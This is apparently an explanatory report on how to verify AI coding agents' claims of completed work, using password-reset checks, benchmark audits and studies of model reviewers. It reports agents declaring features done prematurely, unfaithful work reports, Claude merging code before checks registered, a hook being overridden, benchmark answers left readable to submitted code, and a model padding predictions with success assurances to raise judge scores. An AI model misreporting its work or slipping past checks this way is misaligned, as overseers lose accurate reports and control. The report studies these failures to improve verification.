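|---|---|---|---|
| Response code 200 | The web server's reply | The server answered the request | Whether the account exists and whether any message will follow |
| Queued message | The mail queue | The application created a message for this address | Whether anything sends it, and whether its link works |
| Delivered message | The test customer's mailbox | This message reached this mailbox | Whether the link works, and whether other mail providers accept the message |
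| Link sets a new password | The login page, using the new password | The customer can get back into her account | Whether the old password also still works |
| Old password rejected | The login page, using the old password | The old password no longer opens the account | Whether the new one does, and whether devices already logged in stay logged in |
| Identity of the running build | The processes that answer requests | Which version customers are using | Whether that version works |

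The 200 response is especially weak evidence here. Many sites give the same reply whether or not an address has an account, so that strangers can't find out who the customers are. The shop would have returned 200 the whole time the links were broken.

Where an agent reads a signal matters as much as the signal. The application's log may contain the line "email sent" because the program wrote it just before trying to send. The mailbox is better evidence because it holds the message. Similarly, a page reading "Your password has changed" comes from the code under repair, whereas a login attempt uses the stored password. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic engineers, describes a similar check for a chat application, which sends a message, confirms that it appears, then reloads the page and confirms that it is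 still there. Without the reload, the check would pass even if the message existed only in the browser.

### Clear what an earlier run left behind

Old evidence could make the shop's check pass for the wrong reason. The test mailbox might already contain a reset message from yesterday. The browser might still be logged in, in which case the account page would open whatever password the agent typed. A test that always sets the same new password might find that it already worked before the run began. The agent should therefore run the check in this order:

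1. Log in with the old password, confirm that it works, and log out.
2. Request a reset and note the time.
3. Wait for a message that arrived after that time, and open its link in a browser session with no stored login.
4. Set a new, randomly generated password.
5. Log in with the new password in another empty session.
6. Try the old password and confirm that the site rejects it as incorrect.

The check logs in with the old password at the start because the rejection at the end is evidence about the reset only if that password worked before. If it had never worked, or if the login service had crashed, the site would refuse it whatever the reset had done. Gao cleared the mock's record before calling flush for much the same reason.

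Leftover data has also distorted published measurements. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them instead of computing them.

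Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a larger error to τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. To score a run, τ-bench records the final state of the agent's database, resets the database, replays the reference solution and compares the two results. That comparison is correct, but τ-bench then leaves the reference solution's result in the database instead of restoring the agent's. Chen's scoring program read the database after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing any records would have passed when it should have failed.

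Chen then replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 runs on clean databases. Runs with a correct final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The success rate, which also depends on what the agent tells the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third among the four agents. The replay is convincing because all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly. τ-bench's own program doesn't read the database a second time, so the error doesn't affect the scores it produces.

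### Run the check on what users will get

A check at the production address may not test the new version, because many sites replace their servers one at a time. Suppose three of the shop's four servers run the new build, and each request for a link goes to one of the four at random. The check will pass three times out of four, while a quarter of the affected customers still receive broken links. Reading the commit from one reply would not reliably reveal this either, since that reply probably comes from a new server. The agent has to check all four servers, or wait until the deployment has finished before running the check.

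The build must also write the commit identifier into the program itself. If the server reads it from a settings file instead, an agent could update the file while the old code keeps running.

### Break it on purpose

A check that looks thorough may still be unable to fail. The most direct way to test this is to introduce faults into a separate copy of the site and run the check against each fault. All the runs below use the address with a plus sign, except the one marked "ordinary address".

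| Fault | 200 | Queued | Delivered | New password works | Old password rejected | Build is 7c1e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing sends the queued mail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not run | Not run | Pass |
| The reset saves a garbled password | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The old password stays valid | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
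| The servers run the previous build | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The servers run the previous build, ordinary address | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The reset changes every customer's password | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With an ordinary address, the previous build passes everything except the identity check. An agent that tested the repair with such an address would learn nothing about the bug, because customers with ordinary addresses never had a problem. Zhu and colleagues give a simpler example of inputs that can't reveal a fault. The function relu returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. A test that uses only negative numbers can't distinguish it from a function that always returns zero.

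The last and most alarming fault in the table is a database update that lacks the condition limiting it to one account. The reset then gives every customer the same new password, and all six signals still pass. Catching this requires a seventh signal to confirm that a second test account, which nobody has reset, still accepts its own password. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks comparing final states check the records a task should leave alone as well as those it should change.

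Another useful way to test a check is to run it on an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules did not allow anyone to change, so an agent that did nothing left the database in the correct state.

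The opposite experiment, which also matters, is to reword the reset email without changing the link and confirm that the check still passes. Chen's audit includes a control of this kind, in which the scorer has to accept an alternative spelling of a correct answer.

For a bug fix, the original bug can serve as the fault. Anthropic's guide *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises developers to have Claude write a test that reproduces the bug, run it, and confirm that it fails for the expected reason. Claude must then fix the code without editing the test. The guide calls a later pass "proof the bug is gone", which is too strong. The official flush test met this standard and still accepted Qwen's patch. The shop could also write its test first, see it fail and then pass, and still have the old build in production.

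Forcing branches and emptying library methods, as Rahman et al. and Ma et al. did, are more systematic ways to introduce faults. For a single feature, a few faults chosen from the list of required states will often expose a check that can't fail.

### When "not applicable" hides a failure

Checks are also programs with bugs, so they need testing too. Chen wrote eight checks for scoring programs and tested them by planting 21 variants of seven kinds of defect in the scorers for three targets: two parts of τ-bench and a small domain written for the study. In six of the 63 combinations, Chen could not find a difference in behaviour between the faulty scorer and the correct one. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on the correct scorer.

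All three misses involved the same variant. One of Chen's checks makes the scorer hit an error partway through its work. A correct scorer restores the database and passes the error on, but this variant caught the error and continued. The check applied only when the scorer passed an error on, so it recorded the case as "not applicable" instead of as a violation.

A summary by kind of defect would have hidden this, because the checks caught at least one variant of each of the seven kinds on every target. Chen also wrote the faults, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the checks would find.

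Missing results also cause trouble in everyday projects. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a repository whose rules were meant to stop anyone from merging code before it had passed its checks. Claude pushed its changes and merged them at once, before continuous integration had registered any checks, so the rules did not block the merge. Some of the checks later failed on code that was already in the main branch. None of the project's 154 tests covered its core function.

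Anthropic's documentation describes a hook that prevents Claude from ending its turn until a script passes. But after eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the hook and lets the turn end, so someone who finds the agent idle can't assume that the script passed.

The remedy is to list the expected results in advance and require an explicit pass for each one, so "Not run" in the shop's table must count against the claim. Chen's published package applies this rule to its data files, counting a file as verified only if it is present and its contents match a stored fingerprint.

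A newly written check may also never run. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends trying it on a fresh task and confirming that the new step appears in the output.

### Widen the check or narrow the claim

After these experiments, the agent will know of gaps that it has not closed. Some, such as the missing second account, are easy to close, but others would take a lot of work. For example, the shop could open accounts with dozens of mail providers, but it would be more sensible to name the one it tested.

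An honest report might then read: "Commit 7c1e is running on all four servers. At 14:05 I reset the password of one test account with a plus sign in its email address. The reset email arrived. The new password works and the old one no longer does. A second account is unaffected. I did not test other mail providers or devices that were already logged in." This is longer than "password reset works in production", but a reader can tell what is still uncertain.

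Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends asking Claude to show the command it ran and its output instead of asserting success. Raw output helps only if the reader can see how it relates to the claim.

### What a stronger check adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change someone's confidence. It combines the share of patches that are correct before testing with the chances that correct and wrong patches pass:

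P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / [P(pass | correct) × P(correct) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones pass. These numbers are illustrative.

- If 30% of the wrong patches pass, the check accepts 570 correct patches and 120 wrong ones. A pass means that a patch is correct with probability 570/690, or 83%.
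- If only 5% of the wrong patches pass, the check accepts 570 correct patches and 20 wrong ones. The probability rises to 570/590, or 97%.

The stronger check reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong from about one in six to one in thirty. It doesn't accept any more of the good patches, so the pass rate falls from 69% to 59%. A team that judged its agent by its pass rate would think the agent had become worse.

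The same check is worth more to some teams than to others, because the result also depends on how often the agent is right to begin with:

| Correct before the check | Correct after a pass, if 30% of wrong patches pass | Correct after a pass, if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 83% |
| 60% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

If an agent is nearly always right, few wrong patches remain after even the weak check, and the stronger one may not be worth running. But when an agent usually fails, a patch that passes the weak check is still more likely to be wrong than right.

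Few teams know what share of wrong patches their checks let through. They can get a rough estimate by planting faults, but a handful is not enough. A check that misses 45% of such faults would catch five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A team could rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence only if the check caught 59 in a row. That conclusion would hold only if the planted faults resembled the agent's actual mistakes.

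### Checks that share a mistake

It is tempting to multiply the error rates of several checks. If two checks each pass 30% of wrong patches, both should pass only 9% of them, and a patch that passes both would be correct with probability 94%. That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The general rule is:

P(A and B pass | wrong) = P(A passes | wrong) × P(B passes | wrong and A has passed)

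Suppose the shop has a unit test, a test of the web interface and a full browser test, and all three use the address ana@example.com. The previous build passes all three. Given that it passed the unit test, the other two passes give no further evidence about how it handles plus signs, because all three tests rely on the assumption that any address will do. For this fault, the second factor in the formula is 1.

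The assumption limits what more checks of the same kind can achieve. Suppose that 80 of the 120 wrong patches that passed the weak check fail only for unusual addresses. More tests with ordinary addresses might catch the other 40, but these 80 will still pass. Even if the new tests accept every good patch, at most 570 of the 650 patches that pass, or 88%, will be correct. Adding one test with a plus sign in the address could catch more wrong patches than adding a hundred with ordinary addresses.

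The 1,297 tests in the missing-column case had the same weakness. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can easily repeat a misunderstanding in both. A second check is most useful when it differs from the first in something that could be wrong, such as the data, the environment or the source of the expected answer.

### What happens when agents use the software

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to have Claude build large web applications over many sessions. Claude often marked features as complete too early. It ran unit tests and sent requests to the development server with the command-line tool curl, but did not notice that features did not work from end to end.

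Anthropic had an agent in the opening session write a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it, and mark them all as failing. Later agents could change only whether a feature was marked as passing. Anthropic also gave Claude a tool for operating a browser and told it to test as a human user would. Anthropic reports that the browser tool improved performance dramatically, but its post includes no figures and no comparison that isolates the tool's effect.

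Even with a browser, Claude could not see the alert boxes that the browser draws outside the page, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

A curl request is sometimes an adequate way to check an outcome. Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents on his weblog, tells agents to use curl to explore the interfaces that his web applications offer to other programs. A request sent from the command line uses those interfaces as other programs would, but it leaves out the browser and page involved when a customer clicks a link in an email.

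Anthropic extended the idea in *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026. Before coding began, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until they agreed. They settled on 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games. After the coding, the second agent used the application in a browser and examined its database.

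A single agent using the same model had also built a game maker from the same one-sentence request. Its editor looked plausible, but the arrow keys did nothing in the game. In the version built with the second agent, the player could move. Prabaker and Wilson add that the second agent found a fault in the order of the server's routes, the rules that match an address to the code that handles it. The unit tests had passed despite this fault, which a test would miss if it called the handling code directly.

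The second version took about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the first. It also had a third agent that planned a much more ambitious product. Because each version was run only once and they differed in so many ways, the comparison can't show how much the browser checks contributed. With a newer model, Anthropic found that the second agent was unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably, as we would expect from the Bayes table.

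The checking agent still found faults in harder work, such as a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build. The program's recording button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. An agent that checked only the button's appearance would have passed it. The same method could not be used to judge the music, because Claude could operate the controls but not hear the result. The engineers listened and thought the music was poor.

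These accounts are demonstrations and practical advice, and the measured effects come from work on benchmarks. Chen counted the faults that a set of checks caught. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws, and reduced its overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Neither result shows how many more features would work if ordinary development teams adopted the seven steps.

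### Slow tests, live systems and rigid expectations

An end-to-end test, which follows the whole user path, is slow because it waits for real events, such as an email that may take minutes to arrive. A unit test of the shop's link takes milliseconds. Anthropic also warns that chaining several verification steps can use more tokens, which users pay for.

Each added step can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. If a project has 50 such tests and each fails by accident 1% of the time, about 40% of full runs will contain at least one false failure. Teams often respond by rerunning a failed test until it passes, which can badly weaken the check. If wrong patches have intermittent faults that give them an independent 30% chance of passing each run, 66% of them will pass within three attempts, and the probability that a passing patch is correct falls from 83% to 70%. Rerunning does not cause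 this problem when the fault appears every time. A careful team records every attempt and finds out why the results differ.

Tests on a live system can also do damage. The reset check sends mail and changes a password, so it should use an account that belongs to the shop, although a test account created last week may differ from one that a customer opened ten years ago. Deliberate faults, such as the one that changes everybody's password, belong in a separate copy of the system, where they can do no harm. The shop needs both environments, since testing the copy can't show which build is in production.

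*Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026) describes a setup in which Claude Code can use a browser without asking for permission each time. The general principle is to approve reading in advance and require permission for writing, because developers soon stop using a check that needs approval every few clicks. That distinction is hard to apply in a browser, where a click may open a page or place an order. Limiting the agent to a test account gives more protection than approving browser actions as a group.

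A stricter check can also require too much, for instance that the shop's email arrive within five seconds. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to accept every final state that a correct solution could produce. This is hard to do in full, but each requirement in a check should at least correspond to something in the claim.

### What a formal proof would add

A formal proof can cover more than any set of tests. Programmers write a mathematical specification of what the code must do, and a computer verifies a proof that the code meets it for every input. This overcomes the limit Dijkstra described. But the proof depends on the specification and on assumptions about everything outside the proven code.

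Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs through testing and code review, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs arose where an assumption behind the proofs did not hold in practice, mostly at the boundary between the proven code and the ordinary code around it.

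The shop could prove that, after a reset, only the new password opens the customer's account. The proof would still rely on the assumption that the database stores what the program gives it, and it would not show whether the email arrives or which build is running. If the specification covered only that one customer, code that changed everyone's password could satisfy it. Such assumptions can be tested, though. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the boundaries of the proven code, and these could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

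## Can a model judge whether the evidence supports a completion claim?

A user who doubts an agent's report can ask another model to review it. The reviewer may need to read a result correctly, judge what it shows, or write a new check. For the OpenCode plugin, the reviewer would need to see that the startup test passed, notice that it used a mock client, and start the plugin inside OpenCode. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, so a single accuracy figure for "AI review" can mislead.

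### Right verdicts with wrong facts

Separately from the repair attempts, Gao tested how well models read results. In one experiment, two models gave 128 answers to questions about 16 checks, with and without the record of the run and with and without the original issue. A good answer had to state the verdict, get the facts of the run right and claim no more than the evidence supported.

| Answer | Number, of 128 |
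|---|---|
| Verdict and facts correct, claim within scope | 95 |
| Verdict correct, facts wrong | 16 |
| Verdict and facts correct, claim too broad | 11 |
| No verdict delivered | 6 |

All 122 verdicts from the models were correct, but 27 of the answers, more than a fifth, contained a wrong fact or claimed too much. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed these errors. Some of the 16 answers with wrong facts may also have claimed too much.

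In the other experiment, a model was too cautious. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but the verdict right in only 32. In the eight responses that make up the difference, it stated the necessary facts correctly but declined to give a verdict. Changing the instructions affected the two models differently, so Gao offers no wording that works for both. The experiments used repeated questions about a small set of tasks, and the models tested were well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The results show that a model that gets the facts, verdict or scope right can still get the others wrong, but not how often this would happen with a current model.

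### A false diagnosis can accompany a good repair

If models can interpret test evidence, their interpretations might help an agent repair the code. Gao had a model write a note diagnosing a bug, then compared repair attempts with and without the note. Some notes were ordinary diagnoses, and others focused on the operation that the evidence was supposed to cover.

| Tasks | Ordinary note | Note about the operation | No note |
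|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks in C, C++ and Rust | 0 of 3 repaired | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A later comparison with inputs of equal length | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A bug in a C++ library for JSON data | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Three tasks in Python libraries | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two tasks where the agent had to propose edits | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The differences are one or two repairs each and do not all favour the notes. Gao concludes that the notes gave no consistent advantage.

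In the JSON case, the bug was in a function that inserts a list of values into an array. The notes attributed the bug to the iterator the function returned, which marks a position in the array. When Gao replayed the original code in 32 situations, the iterator was right every time, but the array's contents were right in only 20. All four attempts with a note still produced a repair that passed in all 32. An agent that explained its fix by quoting the note would have delivered working software with a false explanation of the bug.

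The explanation may even make attempts less likely to succeed. On two other tasks, attempts given only the note's proposed repair succeeded four times out of four, compared with once with the full note and never without a note. However, Gao had chosen those tasks because notes had already helped on them, and trials on other libraries did not consistently reproduce the benefit.

### Comparing a report with the session's records

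A model can also review the work report itself. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37% of the reports they sampled, built a tool called FaithDetector to find such claims automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it. The model is not given the user's later complaints or the agent's admissions, and it does not run the software. It picks out the claims that the records could support or contradict, checks each one against the records using the team's four categories of unfaithful claim as a guide, and returns a judgement with its evidence and reasons.

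For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims they had labelled themselves.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
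| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the more numerous faithful claims do not dominate it. The recall figures are easier to interpret. Of roughly 480 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector missed about 60 and the plain request missed about 195. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, about 40 versus about 80.

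One report described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in the summary.

Both methods used the same model and records, so the gain came from the procedure, but it is harder to tell which part of the procedure mattered. The plain request did not define "unfaithful". A sensible reader might apply the word only to false claims, whereas the labels also covered claims that went beyond the evidence. A better comparison would have added the labelling rules to the plain request without the four categories.

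Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occur because it requires too much evidence. One agent reported that the command npm install had generated package-lock.json, a file that records the exact version of each installed package. According to the records, the file did not exist beforehand and the installation succeeded in the same directory. Installation normally creates the file, so the claim was labelled as supported, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

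The objection is technically valid, because a user can configure npm not to write the lock file. But a reviewer that required separate confirmation of every routine side effect would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the depth of checking to the decision at stake. By that standard, the reviewer can usually accept the lock file without confirmation, but it must confirm a claim that a fix has reached production.

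The 93% figure also depends on the team's own judgement. The same researchers devised the categories, designed the detector around them and labelled the test claims. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They acknowledge that their labels, and their matching of alarms to claims, may share errors with the detector. Alarms about statements outside the labelled claims did not affect the score. Macro-F1 therefore measures agreement with this team's reading of the records, and labels from independent annotators would provide a stronger test. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support human review, not to replace it.

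### Checks that reject every solution

FaithDetector can flag that nobody has tested the plugin inside OpenCode, but it can't run the test. Somebody has to write the missing test, and two benchmarks from October 2026 measure how well agents do this.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave agents the instructions and environment for a task and asked for a verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects the rest. The 222 tasks include code changes, calls to outside tools and changes to stored records. The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden solutions, 1,566 of them valid and 3,427 invalid, and scored it:

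score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. These are some of the 19 models, including the best and the worst:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
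| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. On tasks that involved code changes, the models' verifiers accepted on average only 40.2% of valid solutions.

The high rejection rates are less impressive because many verifiers rejected everything. For the nine models whose detailed records Yin and colleagues analysed, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers that rejected everything for 68 to 75 of the 222 tasks, depending on the settings. Such a verifier never gives a false pass, but an agent told to work until its code passes could keep rewriting correct code.

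In one task, an agent had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why an account was closing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools but left out a query that only reads the customer's history, which the rules allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. The model had tried the verifier on its own solution, which did not use the query. That trial never passed, because the model had already used up its allowance of test runs, and its final message acknowledged the gap.

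Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 verifiers with unjustified rules of this kind. For eight of them, the agent's own trial solutions happened to follow the rule, so the trials could not reveal it. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed a trial. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is.

This is consistent with *TestSuiteBench*, where about 95% of the tests written by the best models were valid, because a verifier gives one verdict on the whole solution. If 5% of the tests in a suite of 50 are wrong, that is two or three tests, and any one of them is enough to reject a correct program. Most projects have no reference program that would expose the wrong tests.

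Established checks have faults too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of errors in the source benchmarks. In 35 of those, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Checks that copy the code

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, gave agents a written requirement and an existing implementation, and did not tell them whether the implementation met the requirement. The instructions told the agents to treat the requirement as the standard. For each of 291 tasks, an agent had to write checks, along with the inputs on which to run them. The researchers counted the checks as faithful if they did all of the following:

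- rejected a version of the code that violated the requirement
- accepted the correct original
- accepted other versions that differed from it only where the requirement allowed.

None of the four agents wrote a faithful check, one that catches the violation without rejecting acceptable code, on more than 63% of the tasks. The violations were hard to catch because each had already passed the project's own tests. The agents' detection rates were 11 to 22 percentage points higher than their rates of faithful checks, because some checks that caught the violation also rejected acceptable code.

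The agents tended to take their expectations from the code they were shown, even though they had a written specification. When Zhong and colleagues showed them an implementation that violated the requirement, each agent's rate of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 points, because more of its checks accepted the violation or rejected the correct version. Charoosaei and colleagues had found something similar in tests that treated a planted fault as correct, but their model had no written specification.

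Weak inputs explain a smaller part of the failures, at most 33% to 42% depending on the agent. Language models created the violations and decided whether they were genuine, so some of the tasks may be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed 98% of the models' decisions.

### A judge that can run the code

A reviewer can also work inside the environment where the agent worked. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built such a reviewer, SWE-Judge, for a benchmark of 489 tasks drawn from three versions of SWE-bench. In the full version of each task, an agent has to set up the project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix. SWE-Judge, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, reads the agent's changes and the official fix, examines the logs, and can run tests or write new ones.

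SWE-Judge disagreed with the benchmark's fixed scoring scripts 3,267 times. Guan and colleagues attribute 36.0% of the disagreements to scripts that were too strict, and 32.8% to breakdowns, such as a script that could not read a build tool's output although all 108 tests had passed. In another 27.0%, the script was too lenient:

- For the automation tool Ansible, an agent wrote a test that imported a function introduced by the fix. On the old code, the test crashed at the import, before it had checked anything. The script required a failure before the fix and a pass afterwards, and it counted the crash as the failure.
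- For the security scanner Vuls, an agent's test called a function that the fix had not changed. It passed both before and after the fix, but the script gave it full marks.
- For Django, a patch made one kind of tuple work and broke ordinary lists. The script looked only at the tests for the reported bug. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests would have caught the broken lists.

SWE-Judge's most useful ability is writing its own checks. In one task, an agent had to make NodeBB, a program for running online forums, delete users' profile images from the disk when they were no longer needed. The agent's tests did not cover deleting an account. SWE-Judge created dummy images, deleted the account and found three files still on the disk. It then corrected a mistake in its test settings, reran the test and reached the same conclusion. It wrote its own scripts in 34.6% of its evaluations of the full task.

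Human annotators agreed with SWE-Judge in 366 of its 371 disagreements with the scripts. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because before deciding, the annotators saw its score, its reasoning and an analysis written by a language model, which may have influenced them.

SWE-Judge also had the official fix, which a user reviewing new work would not have. When Guan and colleagues withheld it, the average score for the same agents' code in the full task rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Almost all the inflation was in the part of the score based on reading the code, while the part based on running it hardly changed.

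### Does a reviewer share the author's blind spots?

If a model misunderstands a request, another model trained on similar material may misunderstand it in the same way. Its approval would add little evidence, like the password-reset tests that all used an ordinary email address. Defenders of model review can reply that a reviewer with better evidence does not have to be more capable than the author. It can read the full record of the session or use the software instead of relying on the author's summary.

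The two October benchmarks indirectly support the objection. In *VerifierBench*, the agent that made a mistaken assumption also chose the trial solutions, so it was reviewing its own work. In *SpecGuardBench*, the agents followed code that someone else had written, which is closer to what happens when a reviewer starts by reading the author's patch. Such a reviewer can adopt the author's mistake even if it would not have made that mistake alone.

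Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models acting as judges can be influenced by confident language about completion. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulated an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judges without making the predictions more accurate.

SWE-Judge provides the best evidence for the reply. Without the official fix, it gave higher scores to code it had only read, but its scores from running the code stayed nearly the same. The three leftover images in NodeBB would have been on the disk regardless of what the author or reviewer believed about the patch.

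Records are a less reliable protection because the reviewer still has to use them. In the FaithDetector experiment, the model given a plain request had access to the full record and missed 40% of the unfaithful claims. Gao found a more basic failure. In 16 trials, a model saw the results of three checks on a proposed repair, then had to choose the best of three repairs and predict how each would do. Four final answers contradicted results the model had already seen, and only three combined the right choice with correct predictions. Automatically pointing out the contradictions raised the number with both right from three to six, but so did an ordinary second review.

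Guan and colleagues also tested whether a judge favours models from its own company. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 judge the same work, and the shares of tasks they counted as solved differed by less than three percentage points. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 did not favour Claude Sonnet 4.6 over other companies' models, apart from a negligible difference on one kind of task. These results are reassuring about favouritism, but two judges can also agree because both missed the same fault.

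None of these studies settles the dispute. Settling it would require giving identical evidence to reviewers from the same family as the model that wrote the code and to reviewers from other families, then comparing which faults each misses. Until someone does this, it is safer for the reviewer to derive its check from the user's request before it reads the patch or the report, and then run that check on the software.

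The reviewer's check needs testing too. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that the check accepts a correct solution, then changing a detail of the solution that the request leaves open and confirming that the check still accepts it. In the credit-card task, running the check on a solution that looked up the customer's history would have exposed the bad rule. Yin and colleagues have not yet measured how much this advice improves the checks that agents write.
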